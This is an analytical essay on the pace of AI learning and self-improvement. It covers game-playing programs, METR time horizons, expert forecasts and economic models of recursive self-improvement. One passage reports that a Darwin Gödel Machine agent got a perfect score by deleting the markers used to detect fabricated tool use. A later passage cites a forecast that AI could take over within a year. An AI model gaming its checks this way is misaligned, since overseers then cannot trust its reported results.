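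Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so the program can compute what follows from any move without trying it in the world. A game ends within seconds and the computer scores it, so nobody has to judge whether the program played well. Losing does no harm, and the rules don't change during training. Silver and colleagues describe their approach to Go as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. A program learning to teach children to read would need months of data to measure whether a lesson had worked, and it would have to try its bad lessons on children. The two programs show that machine learning can run far faster than human learning when a computer can supply both the practice and the scores, but they give little evidence of how much of the world's work meets that condition.

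### Better ways of learning

Developers can also replace the learning method, whereas people can improve how they study but can't swap their neurons for a better design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs for AlphaGo Zero's network on a fixed set of games, two changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of the time.

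In that case, people found the improvements, at the speed of human research. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which AI agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Hall had expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because in 2007 automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. AI systems have instead learned to program early, which makes changes of method easier to automate than he supposed.

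How much faster would a population adapt if its members could direct their own improvement? Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of this in November 2026. In each generation the world is in one of two states. Individuals choose between two actions without knowing the state, and only those whose action suits it have offspring. If action a succeeds with probability p, a family line grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose a. A line in which a fraction f choose a instead loses growth each generation equal to

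R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". Near the optimum, it is proportional to the square of the gap between f and p.

The environment then changes once and for good. In their worked example p goes from 0.40 to 0.60, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. The population can adapt in one of three ways:

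- Under Darwinian evolution behaviour never changes, and the population adapts only because the well-suited line outbreeds the other.
- Under Lamarckian evolution individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation, here 10%.
- Under agent-directed evolution individuals first generate one or more variants of themselves. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, here 50%. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes 10% of what is left.

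For the third case the rule is

new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old gap

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, or the largest of several such numbers if there are several variants. To bring regret down to 1% of its starting level takes about 145 generations of Darwinian evolution, 22 of Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 of agent-directed evolution with a single variant. Ten variants reduce the last figure only to 3.9, because no variant can close more than half the gap.

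The figure of 22 comes from closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. After 22 generations, a tenth of the original gap is left, and the square of a tenth is 1%. The agent-directed figure is lower because the model adds a second step that can only help. A typical variant closes a quarter of the gap, two and a half times what learning closes. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution only if learning is fast enough. With λ at 1%, it takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution.

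A generation in the model is also a round of improvement of unspecified length, so the results don't show how long adaptation takes. If a machine has to test its variants one after another, more variants make each round longer and can slow adaptation. The Darwinian figure also doesn't describe human societies, which pass on what they learn through teaching and books. In this model people are Lamarckian, and partly agent-directed when they run experiments and keep the best result. The model contributes to the argument about AI by explaining why searching among variants helps and when it stops helping.

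The model assumes that learning ability and search effort stay fixed from one generation to the next, so an improved agent does not get any better at improving. Lo and Zhao point out that real recursive self-improvement could be faster for that reason. The model also assumes that every attempt moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best one, so real progress could also be slower. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator a wrong target, the agents approach it just as quickly, and more variants get them there sooner. Similarly, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its developers used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying fault.

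### How much practice machines need

None of this makes a machine learn more from each example, and people still learn far more per example than machines do, in games as well as in language. A chess player who needs 11,000 hours to become a master could play about 11,000 hour-long games in that time. AlphaZero played 4,000 times as many, though it also became much stronger than any master.

Sceptics who think human-level AI is far off often cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which opponents build up economies and armies in real time. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar's network first learned by imitating human games, which brought it to roughly gold rank, a middling level. Versions of the program then trained against one another in a league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the resulting program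 ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reports that AlphaStar trained for 44 days, equivalent to about 200 years of play. Sceptics cite 60,000 years, perhaps because they count the whole league of agents rather than a single one. A person who plays ten hours a day for five years accumulates about two years of play. On these figures, AlphaStar needed between 100 and 30,000 times as much practice as that person, in addition to the human games it imitated.

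The sceptics' main point is that AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed afterwards, while its human opponents went on learning. Some strong players suspected that its results levelled off because the few people at the top played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. On this view, a program might win a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-a-hundred match spread over a month. The evidence is anecdotal, and opponents could not easily have prepared for AlphaStar because DeepMind entered it in public matches secretly. HotHardware reports, though, that 50 to 100 people could still beat it.

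Most work resembles that longer match. Customers, competitors and regulations change, and a person adjusts after a few surprises. A machine that needs thousands of examples of each new situation may still be collecting them when the situation changes again. For many skills, the examples don't exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, important negotiations happen in private, and some factory tools have only a few users. More computing power does not create those records. If the sceptics are right, machines will have more trouble adapting to the world than people will have adapting to machines.

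One reply is that a machine can make up for inefficient learning by practicing more. Adaptation depends on elapsed time, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours, however inefficient its practice was. When a computer can generate the experience, inefficient learning takes more chips and electricity rather than more years. This works for games and for much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It doesn't help the program that is learning to teach reading, because it can't get examples faster than children learn.

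A model's training also serves every copy of it, so the practice time per copy can be short. If a million copies of AlphaStar were in use, even 60,000 years of practice would come to about 22 days each, whereas every human player has to put in years of her own. This argument is strong for skills that many people need in the same form, such as translation or contract review, but weak for procedures peculiar to one office, where a single copy would have to do all the learning itself.

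The sceptics' case is strongest where experience is scarce or conditions change between training runs. If a new version of StarCraft made the old strategies useless and DeepMind repeated its 44-day training, AlphaStar would be out of date for about six weeks. That delay would matter far more if the game changed every month than if it changed every ten years. A machine that learns inefficiently can still outpace people if it can be retrained faster than they can adjust.

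### Learning after release and the supply of human data

Retraining would matter less if a system could keep learning while it worked. Researchers call this continual learning, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes the weights that hold the old knowledge, so a network can lose one skill as it gains another. AlphaGo Zero avoided the problem, but it learned only one game, with fixed rules.

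In 2025 developers generally released language models with fixed weights. A model could use new information in its prompt straight away, sometimes after a single example, and in that respect its sample efficiency could look almost human. But its weights did not change, so it could not use that information once the text was gone. Software could save notes for later sessions, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that notes are a poor substitute for practice. He compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. That November, Google researchers proposed a partial remedy, a network whose parts update at different rates, but they tested it on models far smaller than frontier models. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests another route, in which an agent keeps what it has learned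 by changing its code.

Patel also pointed out that if copies of a model could learn on the job and merge their weights, a model working in thousands of offices would gain experience from all of them at once. Learning on the job, which sceptics see as a weakness of AI, would then become a large advantage, possibly within a short time.

Machine learning also depends on material that people have made. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. Human data also limits what a system can learn by imitation. In Silver and colleagues' experiments with Go, a network trained on human games played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught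 player beat it within 24 hours of training.

Language models can also learn partly without human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that had already learned from human text on problems whose answers a computer could check, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model still got its language and much of its knowledge from people, as AlphaStar got its first strategies from human players. Where a computer can't check the answers, developers still need people to judge them at human reading speed.

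## Measured AI progress, set against human training times and expert forecasts

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from software, where a computer can check many of the answers. METR, a non-profit research group, gives AI agents programming and research tasks and compares the results with how long people take to do the same tasks.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and for each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

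p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. It is 80%, or odds of four to one, when t equals h divided by 4 to the power 1/β.

In METR's first measurement, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

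A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system can count as one long task, because each repair may reveal the next fault.

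### From under four minutes to at least sixteen hours

The table shows METR's readings for some leading models. METR (2026) published the figures up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The reading for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' readings by up to a quarter, so the January figures for the more recent models are probably somewhat high.

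| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
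| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In its January update, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (which it rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. With the new set, its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

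ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that lengthens every human time by the same proportion raises the trend line without changing its slope. An error that varied with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and progress would be faster than it appears.

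The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the progress since GPT-4 was within this easier range, but the recent progress was beyond it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours 14 months later, an 18-fold increase that implies a doubling about every three and a half months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is nearer five months.

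METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a model, it needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure can move a model's reading by many hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

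METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it expects to take people far longer. It published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It isn't clear how far gains from training on problems with checkable answers carry over to work that has no such answers.

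### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizon is based mostly on software tasks, so a broader measure is a useful check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Few models have been run on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. This works if there is enough overlap in the benchmarks used for different models. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 scores 150.

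Epoch's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb for comparing these rates with METR's, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months afterwards, close to METR's long-run and recent figures. The figures agree partly because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured, but the agreement still suggests that the speed-up isn't specific to METR's tasks.

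Tests of public models may lag behind the capabilities of laboratories' unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased models.

### Doublings during a four-year degree

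If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 12 times during a four-year degree and grows about 4,000-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about seven times and grows about 116-fold. The table also covers a short course and the ten years that the chess masters in Gobet and Campitelli's study needed on average.

| Human training | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
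|---|---|---|
| Three-month course | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Four-year degree | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Ten years of chess practice | 145,000-fold | 1.1 billion-fold |

These figures are not a forecast, because nobody knows whether either rate will last four years, and the growth they project by graduation differs by a factor of 35. Starting from 16 hours, 116-fold growth would lead to tasks of about 1,900 hours, close to a working year, and 4,096-fold growth to tasks of more than 30 working years. METR could hardly time people on tasks that long, so it couldn't confirm the trend even if it continued, and the ten-year figures have no practical meaning.

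Task length also doesn't measure skill. A night watchman's shift lasts longer than most operations, but a surgeon needs far more training. The student could already carry out a months-long project, such as editing a school newspaper, before her first lecture. Her degree mainly changes which projects she can do well. The people METR times are also new to each task, like newly hired contractors, and someone who knows the project may finish much sooner. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work.

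METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

It is fairer to compare how long AI and a person each take to reach expert level at something. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. In late 2023, PhD-level experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, while the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, leading models had overtaken the experts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard, but only after people had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had computed for days.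 A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

Margondai and colleagues find that where AI overtakes experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. A student could start a degree when AI is poor at the exam questions in her subject and graduate when it answers them better than her teachers. But answering exam questions is only a small part of what an employer would hire her to do.

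### Reliability on tests and in real research

A tool that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't easily check its work. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's figure for GPT-5's horizon at 80% success, which is 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at 99% success, GPT-5's horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

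Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon but need not slow its growth. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 4 to 7 months, models would reach a given task length at 80% success 8 to 14 months after reaching it at 50%. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks by February 2026, up from tasks of less than 10 minutes a year earlier.

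In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR tests models on contrived tasks and compares them with a small, biased sample of people, and so tells readers almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the point about the tasks. A computer scores them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Witkin is right that a time horizon doesn't translate directly into a claim about jobs. But the ECI also rose faster after April 2024, which is hard to explain if METR's chart reflects only its own tasks.

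Naam accepts that the chart may be accurate for the benchmark but considers it badly misleading about AI research, the work on which any recursive self-improvement would depend. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for agents working inside the companies. Naam uses these rates to estimate that agents achieve 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's trend as flat, but with a longer series available by November, he now describes growth from June to October as dramatically slower than METR's trend.

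The trend in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* looks much steeper. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of success rate. If three and six hours stand for OpenAI's two groups of tasks, METR's curve can be drawn through each month's pair of figures:

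| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | about 19 months |

This calculation is rough because it uses two data points a month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Even so, the calculation shows how agents could make rapid progress on long tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones. In that case, AI could attempt much more each year, but people would still have to check nearly all of its work.

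### Whether the gap between AI and people is widening

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) rejects the general claim that the gap between people and AI is widening. Margondai and colleagues point out that METR's tasks are far shorter than the work professionals routinely sustain, so on that measure AI is behind people and catching up. AI is ahead on some bounded tests with clear answers, but people keep an advantage elsewhere. In one set of research-engineering tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

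Some of this evidence is already old. Margondai and colleagues cite low AI scores from 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but models have since improved sharply on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The researchers acknowledge that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. They give less weight to results that companies report about their own products, and these include most of the strongest claims that AI has overtaken experts.

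Their conclusion is about how AI's abilities compare with people's. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between AI's capabilities and society's means of controlling them, which can widen even while AI is less capable than people. For example, a small company's defences may already be unable to stop an agent that can do half of a security expert's job.

### How well forecasters have done

Fast progress is easier to adapt to if people see it coming. In late 2023, AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of expert opinion, asking 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's survey. It gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close,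 and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions.

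Superforecasters and experts have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in 2025.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the expected date for the first "weakly general" AI has moved later, and as of July 2026 it was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The date may have slipped because nobody is trying to build and test one system for all four tasks, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

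Specialists have also underestimated near-term progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest AI time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team did not expect the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR estimated a factor of about two.

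Forecasts of very fast progress have a mixed record too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a curve on which AI could complete four-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, and a commenter on tdo's post doubted that any model would reach four hours within the year. None did, but by Naam's account Mythos Preview got there in early 2026, so the curve was only months early as a forecast of test results. Naam calculates that it overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold, although the AI Futures Project had warned that the gap between tests and real work could be large.

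Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi himself puts the chance that a superintelligent system able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and disagrees with the AI Futures Project on this estimate. According to the magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is a later date for a less demanding milestone.

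Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, continued progress at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. A university designing a degree for students who will graduate that year would do better to keep the later years of the course open to revision than to plan for only one of these outcomes.

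## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Forecasts differ so widely partly because nobody knows how much AI will contribute to AI research. Progress speeds up if each improvement helps researchers find the next one sooner, but it may slow down if each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Economists and philosophers have modelled how these two effects combine, and AI companies have begun to publish relevant figures.

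### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so high recalcitrance means that a lot of effort produces only a small gain. While people do most of the research, optimisation power depends on how many researchers there are and how good they are. After crossover, it rises with the system's own intelligence. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, there are three simple cases:

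- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is proportional to the square of intelligence, which reaches infinity in finite time.

The equation makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it yields no predictions without an estimate of recalcitrance. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, looked for evidence of what returns a system would get on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the use of its thinking to become better at thinking. He took human evolution as one guide. Human brains are more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky argued that the gain in ability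 does not suggest steeply diminishing returns. But natural selection produced these brains, and it did not become better at designing them as they improved. The comparison is therefore evidence about how hard minds are to improve, but it doesn't show what happens when an improved mind takes over the work.

### Why Good's conclusion does not follow

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intelligence explosion may not follow once a machine can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. The reason is that ideas can become harder to find. Suppose each machine designs one that is twice as efficient, which has the same effect as doubling the research staff. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long, so progress will keep slowing down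 even though every machine designs a better one.

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this effect in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software, the amount of research labour is A multiplied by the available computing power. With computing power held constant, the equation becomes

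dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, because the exponent then exceeds 1. Good's conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that adding researchers speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. Ord also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. It would lead to an enormous number of AI researchers, but they would not necessarily be cleverer than the first.

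### Software progress on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research but the stock of computer chips stopped growing. They combine the two effects into a single number, r, the number of times software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research effort doubles. In terms of Jones's model, r is λ divided by β. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

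| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

In the first case, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle, software would still improve about 32-fold in 300 days. They estimate, very roughly, that this is similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. People already struggling to adapt would get little relief in the first year of a fizzle.

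Eth and Davidson estimate r from Epoch AI's work on how fast algorithms have improved and how fast the number of researchers has grown. Epoch's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Image recognition is the most relevant to frontier AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. If the average researcher also became more productive, effort grew faster than this count and the true r is lower.

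Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to between about 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out gains in what AI can do and improvements made after training. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all these advances while computing power was growing. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. With some reluctance, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. Each adjustment is a judgment large enough to change the answer, so the estimate shows that an explosion is plausible but not that it is likely.

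### The feedback loop today

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues model the partly automated research of today. Their main feedback loop has three steps:

1. Researchers improve algorithms, so that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power. They estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.
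2. With better algorithms and the same computing power, developers train more capable models.
3. The more capable models help researchers find further improvements to the algorithms.

There is also a shorter loop, because existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. To measure the strength of a loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of its steps, and then they add up the loops. Progress becomes self-sustaining if

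a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvement when existing efficiency rises by 1%, b is the change in that rate when capabilities rise by 1%, and c is the change in capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. If the total is above one, a 1% gain in efficiency makes improvements arrive more than 1% faster, so the growth rate itself rises. If the total is below one, growth slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that a on its own is well below one.

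### The 15% threshold

To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as Eth and Davidson's r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

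They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher, which makes the third term 6.5. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute would.

The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

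Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this term, but they make a rough check. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold, so the loop appears too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

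Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point, rather than 9%. Labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

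The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole development process. The table leaves out the small-scale figure and shows what each of the others would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
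|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, since OpenAI alone reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. If effort grew tenfold a year along with efficiency, the threshold would return to 15%. That 9% is below 15% is reassuring only if the return to research is close to one, which companies could check with their own data.

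At 9% per point, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.6%. Under full automation, that gain would raise effort by at least 1%, because the same chips could run 1% more AI researchers. By this rough calculation, today's feedback loop is a little more than half as strong as the one Eth and Davidson analyse.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

Even if AI research accelerates, AI might not improve faster at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which contribute to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at making programs run faster, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at running a clinic or negotiating a contract. Mathematics, software and parts of chemistry might then advance very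 fast, while most workers see no sudden change in what AI can do for them.

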